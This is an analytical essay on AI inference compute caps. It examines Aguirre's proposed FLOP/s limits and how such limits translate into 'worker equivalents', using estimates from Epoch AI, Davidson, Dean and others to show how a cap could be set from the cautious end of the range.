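# Setting Inference Compute Caps When Estimates of AI Worker Equivalents Differ by Orders of Magnitude

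## What an inference cap limits and why it is counted in workers

An inference cap is a legal or technical limit on how much computation an AI system may perform each second during inference. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of software, or an instruction to another machine. Governments have mostly aimed their rules at training, the earlier computation that creates the model. Inference caps address a different worry, that a developer can train a capable model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. Working together, those copies might match a human workforce far larger than any company employs.

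The cap is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on paper, or one petaFLOP/s. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A given model spends a roughly fixed number of FLOP on each token it writes, so a chip's speed helps determine how much work the model can do on it. A worker equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does as much as one human worker on tasks the AI can do.

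### Aguirre's two caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has proposed two very different numbers for such a cap. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for a hard limit on the computation used to train a neural network and a bound on how fast the network runs. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text at human speed. The September 2024 version of the essay set the bound at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (10 petaFLOP/s) for inference on a given neural network, which is the top of his range for one person's speed.

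In March 2025 Aguirre replaced the essay with a much longer one, *Keep the Future Human*. The new numbers are in its governance chapter, *How to not build AGI*. He asks the jurisdictions that host AI systems to limit the "compute rate of AI model outputs" to 10²⁰ FLOP/s at first, "adjustable as appropriate". Operators would have to report any model that runs above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In a footnote, he equates that threshold, very roughly, with 1,000 H100 chips or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which together cost about 5 million dollars. He also proposes limiting total computation to 10²⁷ FLOP.

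Between the 2024 and 2025 versions, the cap rose ten-thousandfold, and its subject changed from a neural network to what Aguirre calls an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". The second change matters because a developer can run many copies of one network and let them communicate. Suppose a company links 50,000 copies, each running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If the 2024 limit applied to each running copy, the company would have complied. Under the 2025 limit, the linked copies add up to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, five times the cap. On that reading of the 2024 limit, the newer cap is far looser for one fast model but tighter for a very large group of slow ones. The 2025 text is inconsistent about what the cap covers, since the provision refers to model outputs, the explanation to systems, and the table of risk tiers at the end of the essay to "any model".

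Aguirre gives no reason for setting the inference limit at 10²⁰. In a note on the training limit, he writes that 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any developer had used at the time, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a different number. His general rationale for both limits is that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that inspectors can measure and verify. He never states the inference limit in workers.

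The inference cap may simply have been chosen as a round number, since each cap in the essay is exactly a hundred times its reporting threshold. It may also have come from the essay's estimate for o3, an OpenAI model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. Aguirre estimates that o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern-finding, and that competent people solve one in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching one person's speed would therefore take around 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre does not connect this figure to the cap. If the cap were based on it, a system like o3 would be held to about one human's speed, a far stricter rule than a limit on a large workforce.

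### What counts as one system

A cap on a "system" needs a rule for where the system ends. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre bases this rule on the "compute causal graph" of an AI model's output, which is the set of all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed that output. The set includes the model's own inference, the computations that prepared its input, and its training. If an input came from another AI model, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. The rule includes a computation unless there is a clear reason to believe it could not have affected the output.

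Adding up the FLOP in the graph gives the Output Compute of that output. The capped quantity, the Inference Compute Rate, is how fast this total grows along a series of outputs:

rate = (Output Compute of the new output − Output Compute of the previous one) ÷ time between them

Both totals include training, so it cancels out. The rate is then the computation that went into the newest output divided by the time since the previous one, which makes it an average. A system that answers once a minute could run at 10²¹ FLOP/s for six seconds, stand idle for the other 54, and still meet a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

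Suppose a thousand agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) exchange messages, and each uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the low end of Aguirre's figure for human speed. A change in any agent's work could change what the rest produce, so the graph includes all of them, and the swarm runs at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the reporting threshold. This holds even if the agents run in different buildings or belong to different companies. If another model picks the best of a hundred drafts, the 99 rejected drafts count too, since a change in any of them could have altered the choice. If a human picks, the rejected drafts might not count, because Aguirre exempts abandoned training trials that people discarded on their own judgment, and the same logic seems to cover drafts.

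The hardware that might enforce the limit is cruder than this definition. Keep the Future Human describes one mechanism, a list built into each chip of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the size of a cluster. Such a list would constrain the training of large models, which needs very fast links between chips. But agents that exchange text need hardly any bandwidth, so they could cooperate over an ordinary network from several clusters, each within its own size limit.

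Aguirre's definition and his shortcut for applying it give different results when one model serves a thousand unconnected customers. What one customer types has no effect on the answers another receives, so their computational graphs share only the model's training, and under the definition each conversation runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The shortcut, given in the appendix to Keep the Future Human, approximates the rate of a network that runs inference steadily as the total speed of the computer cluster running it, which puts the same service at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. With 100,000 simultaneous customers, the shortcut would put an ordinary chat product at the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, while the definition would still put it at 10¹⁵.

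If the aim is to limit coordinated work, the definition is the better guide, because a hundred thousand unrelated people asking for recipes are not coordinating. But the shortcut would be much easier for an inspector to check. The definition also puts a burden on the operator, because the rule presumes dependence wherever a physical path exists, and requests from different customers pass through the same chips. Some product features, such as a memory shared across accounts, would create real dependence between customers.

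Suppose one system writes a plan, a human manager rewrites it, and a second system carries it out. If the manager changes the plan significantly, the graph of the second system's output stops at the manager, so each system may run at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the pair at twice that. If the manager only forwards the plan, the two count as one system.

Some cut-off of this kind is unavoidable, because otherwise the graph would run back through every AI-written text that ever influenced a person's question, and nearly everything would belong to one system. A human link also slows the exchange to the speed at which a person reads and writes. This slows agents that need to communicate constantly, but has little effect on work that divides into independent parts, where a one-page plan can occupy tens of thousands of agents for a day. Aguirre does not define "significant", so much would depend on how a regulator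 interpreted that word.

In the chapter's wording, the 10²⁷ limit applies to the total computation behind any output, including past inference. A system that ran at the full 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with each output building on the ones before, would use up 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, and sooner once its training is included. It would then need a significant human intervention to restart the count. Elsewhere the essay describes 10²⁷ simply as a limit on training, in which case inference would not count toward it.

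### From FLOP/s to workers

A legislator cannot tell from a number like 10²⁰ FLOP/s what a cap would prevent. Counting in workers is meant to make that clear, and the argument for it has three premises: more workers mean more collective power, compute limits how many workers a system can contain, and people know the conversion between compute and workers well enough to set a cap.

Aguirre thinks that many highly capable systems running in parallel at high speed, and sharing what they know more efficiently than people can, would probably amount to a highly superhuman system even if no single copy did. But some work cannot be divided, and a thousand average mathematicians may never find the proof that one exceptional mathematician would. Aguirre also notes that models get better at some tasks when they spend more computation on each problem, so an operator under a cap can choose between many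 quick workers and fewer careful ones. Still, with the same model, more copies give at least as much power as fewer. The case for a cap requires only this, but a worker count is hard to interpret unless the model is specified.

The claim that compute limits the number of workers is the most secure step. A given model needs some minimum amount of arithmetic to process each token. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 article by Denain, Ho and Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI, uses this relation to count digital workers for the narrow set of tasks that AI systems could then perform. It estimates how many tokens OpenAI's models process in a day, using the company's inference compute budget as one route, and divides by the number of tokens a human worker effectively "processes" in a day of reading, thinking and writing. The limit loosens over time, because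 a more efficient model fits more workers under the same cap.

The conversion is the weak premise. Written out, it is short:

workers = (cap × utilization) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

The denominator is the compute per worker, the FLOP/s that one worker equivalent uses. The formula includes utilization because chips rarely run at their rated speed. Peak compute is the chips' rated speed, delivered compute is what the model's calculations use, and utilization is delivered compute divided by peak compute. When a language model writes text, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 30 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s deliver 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

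If the cap counts delivered compute, utilization drops out of the formula:

workers = cap ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

A law therefore has to specify whether its cap applies to delivered or peak compute. The 2025 essay uses both. Its causal graph counts computations that took place, which is delivered compute, while its cluster shortcut and its conversion into chip numbers appear to use rated speed. Under a cap of 10²⁰, an operator at 30 percent utilization could run more than 300,000 H100s if the cap applies to delivered compute, but only 100,000 if it applies to peak. A peak cap is easier to verify because an inspector can count chips, whereas a delivered cap needs meters that report what the chips did.

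Measured performance also depends on number format, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. Aguirre warns that the difference can be a factor of ten or more, and he suggests 16-bit numbers as the standard. He treats 1,000 H100s as equivalent to 100 B200s, which implies a tenfold jump between neighbouring generations of chip. That jump is probably partly due to a change of format.

The remaining two quantities are harder to estimate. For GPT-4, Aguirre uses 560 trillion FLOP per token, from a leaked document, and about seven tokens per second to keep up with human thought. Multiplying these gives 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker (he gives it as roughly 3 × 10¹⁵), so a delivered cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 25,000 workers.

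But the figure per token looks wrong. A language model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight (a number set in training) that it uses to write a token. At 560 trillion FLOP per token, GPT-4 would need some 280 trillion active weights, while the same essay mentions models with up to trillions. The most likely explanation is that billions of FLOP were mistaken for trillions. Dividing by a thousand lowers the compute per worker to about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and the same cap then allows 25 million workers. The 2023 version also makes its estimate a second way, by multiplying the 128 chips needed for satisfactorily fast output by their rated speed. This gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but that is the peak speed of a machine that would normally serve many users at once, so it is a poor measure of what one user needs.

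The number of tokens per second that counts as one worker is as much a judgment as a measurement. Seven per second is how fast a person thinks in words. To finish a task that takes a person an hour, an AI system may need fewer tokens than that rate implies, or many more because it writes out its reasoning, checks itself and starts again. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimates energy demand from scenarios of AI labour, calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work a "currently poorly measured variable". Taken at face value, the estimates in Aguirre's footnotes imply that the 10²⁰ cap would allow anywhere from one worker (the o3 estimate) to more than 300,000.

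To set a cap, a regulator would first choose a danger line, the number of worker equivalents it wants to keep any one system below, and then multiply that number by the compute per worker. With a danger line of 100,000 workers and Aguirre's GPT-4 figures, the cap on delivered compute is 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about four times what he proposed. Correcting the per-token figure lowers the cap to 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is below the level at which he would ask operators to report.

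## How many workers a given cap allows

Assuming that the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s that Aguirre proposed in 2025 counts delivered compute, the number of workers it allows depends on how much computation each one needs. Researchers have estimated this amount from the human brain, from the speed at which people think, and from the tokens that models use on tasks with a known human completion time. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than three thousand.

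### Three conversions

The shortest calculation divides the cap by the compute needed to match a human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker = 100,000 workers

Nobody has that software, so the figure describes what hardware might suffice in principle, not what any existing model needs. Carlsmith put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 percent. At that level, the cap would not allow even one worker. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues from the rate of signals crossing synapses that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound, which would allow at least a million workers. A reader objected that these signals are highly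 sparse operations and that GPUs run neural circuits quite differently from neurons.

Another method replaces the brain with an actual language model and asks how fast it must write to keep up with a person. Epoch AI takes human thinking speed as 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. It estimates that GPT-5, the OpenAI model in its example, needs 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. For the cap, the steps are:

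10²⁰ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per day

8.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1 to 6 × 10¹¹) = 14 to 86 trillion tokens per day

14 to 86 trillion ÷ 240,000 = 60 to 360 million workers

A model may use many more tokens to finish a job than a person's inner speech would contain. Epoch AI therefore also uses software tasks from METR, a non-profit that times skilled people on tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which comes to 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour working day.

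14 to 86 trillion ÷ (0.8 to 8 million) = 2 to 110 million workers

Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI could have run in the autumn of 2025. It put the company's inference compute at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, delivering about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. OpenAI's entire inference fleet would therefore have slightly exceeded Aguirre's cap, had a regulator treated it as one system. This much compute could produce some 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's usage was near the low end, at around 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

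Dividing by human thinking speed gave 80 million workers, and dividing by the METR figures gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaled down to exactly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the combined estimate is about 6 million, with an interval from 350,000 to 260 million.

Epoch AI says the brain method gives about 100,000 workers for the same fleet, "around 500× smaller" than its final estimate of 7 million. By its own numbers, the gap is 60 to 70×. It doesn't show how it got 500, which would require an estimate of about 50 million workers. That is between the final 7 million and the 80 million from thinking speed alone, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

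The comparison also sets 100,000 brains running day and night against 7 million people who work eight hours a day. If both are counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

### What other forecasters assume

Most forecasts estimate how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run, so their results depend heavily on how much compute the developer has. A cap fixes that amount, so the forecasts can be compared on compute per worker alone.

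Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI would run GPT-4 on the same cluster that had trained it. He estimated that the model used about 10¹² FLOP per token and assumed that one worker produces 10 tokens a second, a deliberately generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. At the resulting 10¹³ FLOP/s per worker, he calculated that a cluster of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could run 300,000 copies, and the cap would allow 10 million.

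Davidson also assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times as many parameters (weights) as the last. He still expected the number of copies to grow, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, because he thought clusters would grow faster than models. Under a fixed cap, the number of workers would instead fall with each generation. A GPT-6 with a hundred times GPT-4's parameters would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker, so the cap would allow 100,000 workers.

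Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that better algorithms would keep the compute needed per token flat. He expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents, each thinking at 100 tokens a minute, about a fifth of the speed that Epoch AI uses. At Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the cap would allow 100 to 600 million workers at his speed, running continuously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed on the clusters of about 2027. He didn't say how much compute each instance would use, so his number can't be converted into a cap.

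The most detailed projection is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the last quarter of 2027, it has the leading company running 600,000 copies of a model at 430 tokens a second each. The model has the equivalent of 2 trillion active parameters, so each token takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP. Dean assumes that humans think at 10 words, or 13 tokens, a second. At that speed, one worker needs 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the cap allows 1.9 million workers. Dean's summary gives a different figure for the end of 2027, a million copies at 50 times human speed, and he does not reconcile the two.

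In the blog post *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates that AI agents spend about 6 dollars, at developers' prices, on work that takes an expert an hour, and that this would pay for half an hour on an H100. Matching one human worker would then take half an H100, or 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of peak compute. This probably overstates the compute, because token prices include the seller's margin.

A more recent estimate counts tokens instead of workers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second if they all served Kimi K2.6, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The figure depends on the length of the requests. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, the range is equivalent to 180 million to 7 billion workers.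 At the 8 million tokens of the most demanding METR figure, the bottom of the range falls to about 5 million workers.

The table applies the same cap to the estimates that give a figure for compute per worker. A worker runs eight hours a day in the Epoch AI rows and continuously in the others.

| Basis of the estimate | Compute per worker (FLOP/s) | Workers at 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Aguirre's 2024 essay | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 25,000 |
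| Human brain, from Open Philanthropy | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| Token prices, from Milkweed | 5 × 10¹⁴ (peak) | 200,000 |
| End of 2027, from Dean | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 1.9 million |
| Combined estimate, from Epoch AI | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 6 million |
| GPT-4, from Davidson | 10¹³ | 10 million |
| METR tasks, from Epoch AI | 9 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹³ | 2 to 110 million |
| Thinking speed, from Epoch AI | 3 × 10¹¹ to 1.7 × 10¹² | 60 to 360 million |

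### The unit slip in the GPT-4 figure

The top row of the table uses Aguirre's suspiciously high figure of 560 TFLOP (trillion FLOP) per token, which is 560 times Davidson's figure for the same model. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same number.

In a reposted copy of the full article, Patel and Wong write that GPT-4 uses about 280 billion parameters and 560 TFLOP to generate each token. A few pages later they count two FLOP per parameter, which gives 560 GFLOP. They also give 3,700 TFLOP for a hypothetical version that uses all 1.8 trillion parameters, where their rule gives about 3,600 GFLOP. Both TFLOP figures are about a thousand times too large. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, reproduces a since-deleted tweet with the same sentence and unit, so the error was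 very probably in the original article.

The article's other details rule out the larger figure of 560 TFLOP per token. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI regularly served more than 4,000 requests at once on its 128-chip inference clusters. At that figure, generating one token for each of 4,000 requests takes 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the 2,000 TFLOP/s that the article quotes for 8-bit arithmetic, 128 H100s would need almost nine seconds, even with no time lost waiting for memory. OpenAI was using the older, slower A100 and still delivered text at reading speed. At 560 GFLOP per token, the same step would take the H100s nine milliseconds.

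One of Aguirre's two further checks on his figure was that it agreed with rough estimates of the brain's computing power. The corrected figure is about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10¹⁵, so the agreement was a coincidence.

The other check was a comparison with Nvidia's published speeds for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, which "give comparable results". Nvidia measured eight of its H200 chips producing 400 tokens a second on short requests and 50 on requests with 120,000 tokens of input. The chips have a combined peak of about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per worker on short requests and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ on long ones at Aguirre's seven tokens a second per worker.

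The long requests just reach the bottom of Aguirre's range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a nearly idle machine can fall well inside it. When the same eight chips served a single user, NVIDIA recorded 10 to 56 tokens a second, which works out to 1 to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker. These figures count the chips' peak capacity, and the model performs far less arithmetic than that. Llama's 405 billion parameters require about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 5.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s at seven tokens a second.

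### What a regulator can measure

Developers know how many parameters their models use for each token, and a regulator could require them to report it. Outsiders have to guess, and Epoch AI puts GPT-5 between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. That range alone makes a sixfold difference to the estimated number of workers a cap allows.

The range widens when the model is unknown. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, and Epoch AI scores it close to GPT-5 on its index of AI capabilities. At two FLOP per parameter, each token takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and the thinking-speed method gives 560 million workers, well above the top of the range for GPT-5. Dean expects the leading model of early 2027 to be equivalent to one with 10 trillion active parameters, about 300 times as many as Kimi uses.

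Processing one token takes two FLOP per parameter, and a model processes its input as well as its output. If a request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Kimi processes nine tokens for every one it writes, which raises the compute to about 580 billion FLOP per written token. With 25,000 tokens of input, which Epoch AI treats as typical for coding agents, the figure is 1.7 trillion, and with 128,000 it is 8 trillion. These figures leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, which also takes more compute as the text gets longer.

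An operator can avoid much of this computation by caching, which means storing the results for text the model has already processed. An agent that works on the same files all day may reuse most of its input this way. The avoided computation would not count against a delivered cap because it never takes place.

Memory also limits output when inputs are long. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored results for the whole conversation from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does. In Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, the output of the world's Blackwell chips falls fortyfold, from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million, as the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Part of that drop comes from extra arithmetic, which counts against any kind of cap, and the rest comes from waiting on memory, which counts only against a peak cap because an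 idle chip delivers no FLOP.

A regulator could measure all of this by running a model on standard requests and counting the arithmetic operations. The standard would have to specify the length of those requests, because the same model can use ten times as much compute per output token when the input is long.

### What the cap's own rules can settle

Utilization is hard to estimate from outside. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 percent for OpenAI's fleet. Eight H200s gave a single user 10 to 56 tokens a second, but the same chips produced 506 to 764 when NVIDIA filled them with simultaneous requests, up to 76 times as much. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and about 30 percent of their rated memory speed.

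This spread in utilization affects the number of workers only if the cap is on peak compute. At 5 to 30 percent utilization, hardware with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s delivers 0.5 to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which reduces the estimate based on thinking speed from 60 to 360 million workers to 3 to 110 million.

The number of workers a cap allows also depends on the precision at which the law counts operations. Developers often run models with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, while Aguirre proposes counting in 16-bit operations. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has a peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 4 bits and about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ at 16 bits. A peak cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s therefore allows 139 racks if the law counts 4-bit operations, but 556 if it counts 16-bit ones. Epoch AI estimates that a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 on short requests. At that rate, the cap allows 20 million workers thinking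 at human speed under the 4-bit count and 80 million under the 16-bit count.

Newer chips and shorter number formats together raise measured speeds. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, runs at about 6,500 tokens a second per chip on the B200 at 4 bits, compared with about 1,600 on the older H200 at 8 bits. A delivered cap also needs a rule for converting between number formats. If the law counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, an operator who switches from 16 bits to 4 can run four times as many workers under the same cap.

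The number of workers that one continuously running AI copy counts as depends on how working time is defined. Measured against an eight-hour day, a copy running 24 hours a day counts as three workers. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it counts as 4.4, since a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. A danger line stated in workers therefore needs to specify working hours, while a cap in FLOP/s does not. If a legislature means 100,000 employees and a regulator reads this as 100,000 continuous copies, their caps would differ by a factor of three or four.

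### Tokens per human hour

Estimates of the number of workers would still differ widely even if regulators measured the FLOP per token exactly and settled every accounting rule. Epoch AI's two methods give a range of 2 to 360 million workers, a factor of 200. Uncertainty about GPT-5's size accounts for a factor of six. The other factor of 33 comes from tokens per human hour, which is 30,000 at thinking speed and as much as 1 million on METR's tasks.

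Input tokens make it even less clear what to count. Milkweed quotes researchers who ran AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR, and found that an eight-hour run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. The cap allows 160,000 to 1 million agents if the operator has to compute every input token afresh, and 10 to 58 million if caching eliminates the compute for input. Both ranges assume that an agent's hour equals an expert's hour, which is generous to the agents, and that a token takes 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The true figure lies somewhere between, depending on how the agent's software handles its files.

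More recent figures from commercial work show the same pattern. In 2026, SemiAnalysis published examples of an Anthropic model building financial models and charts, which suggest that a day of an analyst's work takes 7 to 30 million tokens, mostly cached input. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and estimates that this included about a million output tokens per employee per day. Those tokens mostly assist a person who is also working, so they show how much AI one employee can use, not how much it would take to replace one.

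Better tests would narrow the range for any particular task. A tester can time people on a job, give the same job to a model, and count the tokens it uses. The count should include failed attempts, because a model that succeeds half the time needs about twice as many tokens for each finished task, plus whatever it takes to find out which attempts failed. How well METR's tasks represent other work is a separate question.

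Which tasks to count is a judgement that testing can't settle. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed, while METR's software tasks take several times more. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would therefore allow an enormous workforce for translation but a much smaller one for software. If the worry is automated research or cyberattacks, the average over all office work is the wrong number. The estimate of the brain's compute is also a judgement, because nobody can test it until someone writes software that does everything a brain does.

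### What a headcount leaves out

A worker count is the same for a million slow copies and a thousand fast ones if they produce the same total number of tokens. Epoch AI says in a note that its estimate ignores how fast the systems run. This hardly matters for work that splits into independent pieces, since a thousand translators finish a thousand books in the same time as one translator who works a thousand times faster. But in research or planning, each step depends on the one before, so extra workers spend much of their time waiting for each other.

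A simple model of this multiplies speed by the number of copies raised to a power below one:

output = copies^a × speed

Analysts who estimate how much AI labour would accelerate research have used a penalty of a = 0.7. With that value, doubling the number of copies multiplies output by 1.6, while doubling their speed doubles output.

Dean's summary describes a million copies running at 50 times human speed. That is a million workers if we count copies, or 50 million if we count tokens. With an exponent of a = 0.7, matching their output would take about 270 million workers at ordinary human speed. That figure rises to 2.5 billion at a = 0.5 and falls to 50 million at a = 1. Nobody has measured the exponent for teams of AI agents.

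A token cap can therefore fail to keep an operator below the danger threshold. Suppose a regulator sets the cap to allow 100,000 workers at human speed. Within the same limit, the operator can run 2,000 copies at 50 times that speed, which are equivalent to about 530,000 human-speed workers if a = 0.7.

Running copies faster reduces the total number of tokens the hardware produces, which limits this, but only under some caps. Dean gives an example of a 10-trillion-parameter model on hardware equivalent to 100,000 H100s, which can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy in the second arrangement is thirty times faster, but total output falls by a factor of 15 because the chips spend most of their time moving data. With a = 0.7, the slow arrangement does more than twice as much work as the fast one, so an operator under a peak cap has good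 reason to prefer many slow copies.

Under a delivered cap, the incentive reverses and favors fast copies. The fast arrangement performs a fifteenth as much arithmetic per chip, so an operator can buy fifteen times as many chips and run nearly 15,000 fast copies for the same delivered FLOP/s as the slow arrangement. Those copies do about 2.8 times as much work as the 440,000 slow ones. The delivered cap tracks token output better, but an operator with enough money can use its allowance to run faster copies.

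A headcount also doesn't measure how good the workers are. Epoch AI points out that people can do many things that current systems cannot do with any amount of inference compute. Quality can improve while the compute per worker falls. In Dean's forecast, the most intelligent model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 and goes from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the number of human-speed workers would rise fivefold, from about 380,000 to 1.9 million, but the count would not reflect their higher quality.

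## Setting the cap from the cautious end of the estimates

Estimates of compute per worker differ by a factor of thousands, but a law needs one number. A regulator can get one by multiplying the danger line by a cautious anchor, an estimate from the end of the range at which workers are cheapest to run:

cap = danger line × low percentile of compute per worker

The 5th percentile, for example, is the compute per worker that the regulator thinks has a 1 in 20 chance of being too high. If that probability is correct, a system running at the full cap has a 1 in 20 chance of containing more workers than the danger line allows.

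### Why the modest estimate is the permissive one

If a regulator assumes that one AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the true figure is 10¹³, a system at the cap can run a hundred times more workers than intended. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, it can run only a hundredth of the intended number, which wastes computing power but keeps the system below the level considered dangerous.

The brain-based estimate puts OpenAI's whole fleet at 100,000 workers, against Epoch AI's 7 million. This low figure is easy to misread because it supports scepticism that AI will transform the economy but leads to a permissive cap. A regulator who believes that each worker needs a lot of compute will allow a lot of compute. The estimate also falls below Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, which starts at 400,000 workers, even when both are counted in eight-hour days.

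### An example with a danger line of 10,000

Suppose a legislature wants no single system to contain more than 10,000 worker equivalents. The number is arbitrary and serves only to show the arithmetic. Epoch AI's fleet estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and dividing it by the median and the top of the interval gives the compute per worker:

1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ 7 million workers = 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per worker

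1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ 300 million workers = 3.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per worker

The second figure is the cautious estimate. Since 300 million is the top of a 90 percent interval, it corresponds to the 5th percentile of compute per worker. Multiplying each estimate by 10,000 gives three possible caps. The table shows how many workers each cap would allow under each estimate.

| Cap based on | Cap (FLOP/s) | Workers if the brain estimate is true | Workers if the median is true | Workers if the cheap end is true |
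|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 600,000 | 26 million |
| Epoch AI's median | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 170 | 10,000 | 430,000 |
| Epoch AI's cheap end | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 4 | 230 | 10,000 |

Only the cap in the bottom row keeps the system at or below 10,000 workers in every column. If the median estimate is correct, that cap allows 230 workers, about a fortieth of what the legislature was willing to accept.

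The cap also allows very little hardware. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but this assumes that the chip can skip the many zeros in suitably prepared data. Without that assumption the peak is half as high, about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so two H100s at peak speed would reach the cap of 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the 5 to 30 percent utilization that Epoch AI assumes, it would take between 7 and 40. Dividing Epoch AI's fleet of 480,000 H100 equivalents by 300 million workers gives 16 chips per 10,000 workers, which is within that range. On this basis, the median cap corresponds to about 700 chips and the brain-based cap to about 40,000.

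Epoch AI's interval is somewhat too wide for this purpose, because it describes how many workers OpenAI could run and so includes uncertainty about OpenAI's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the company has between 800,000 and 1.4 million H100 equivalents, of which about 44 percent runs models for users, and its estimate of utilization spans a sixfold range. Neither the size of the stock nor its utilization affects how much delivered compute one worker needs.

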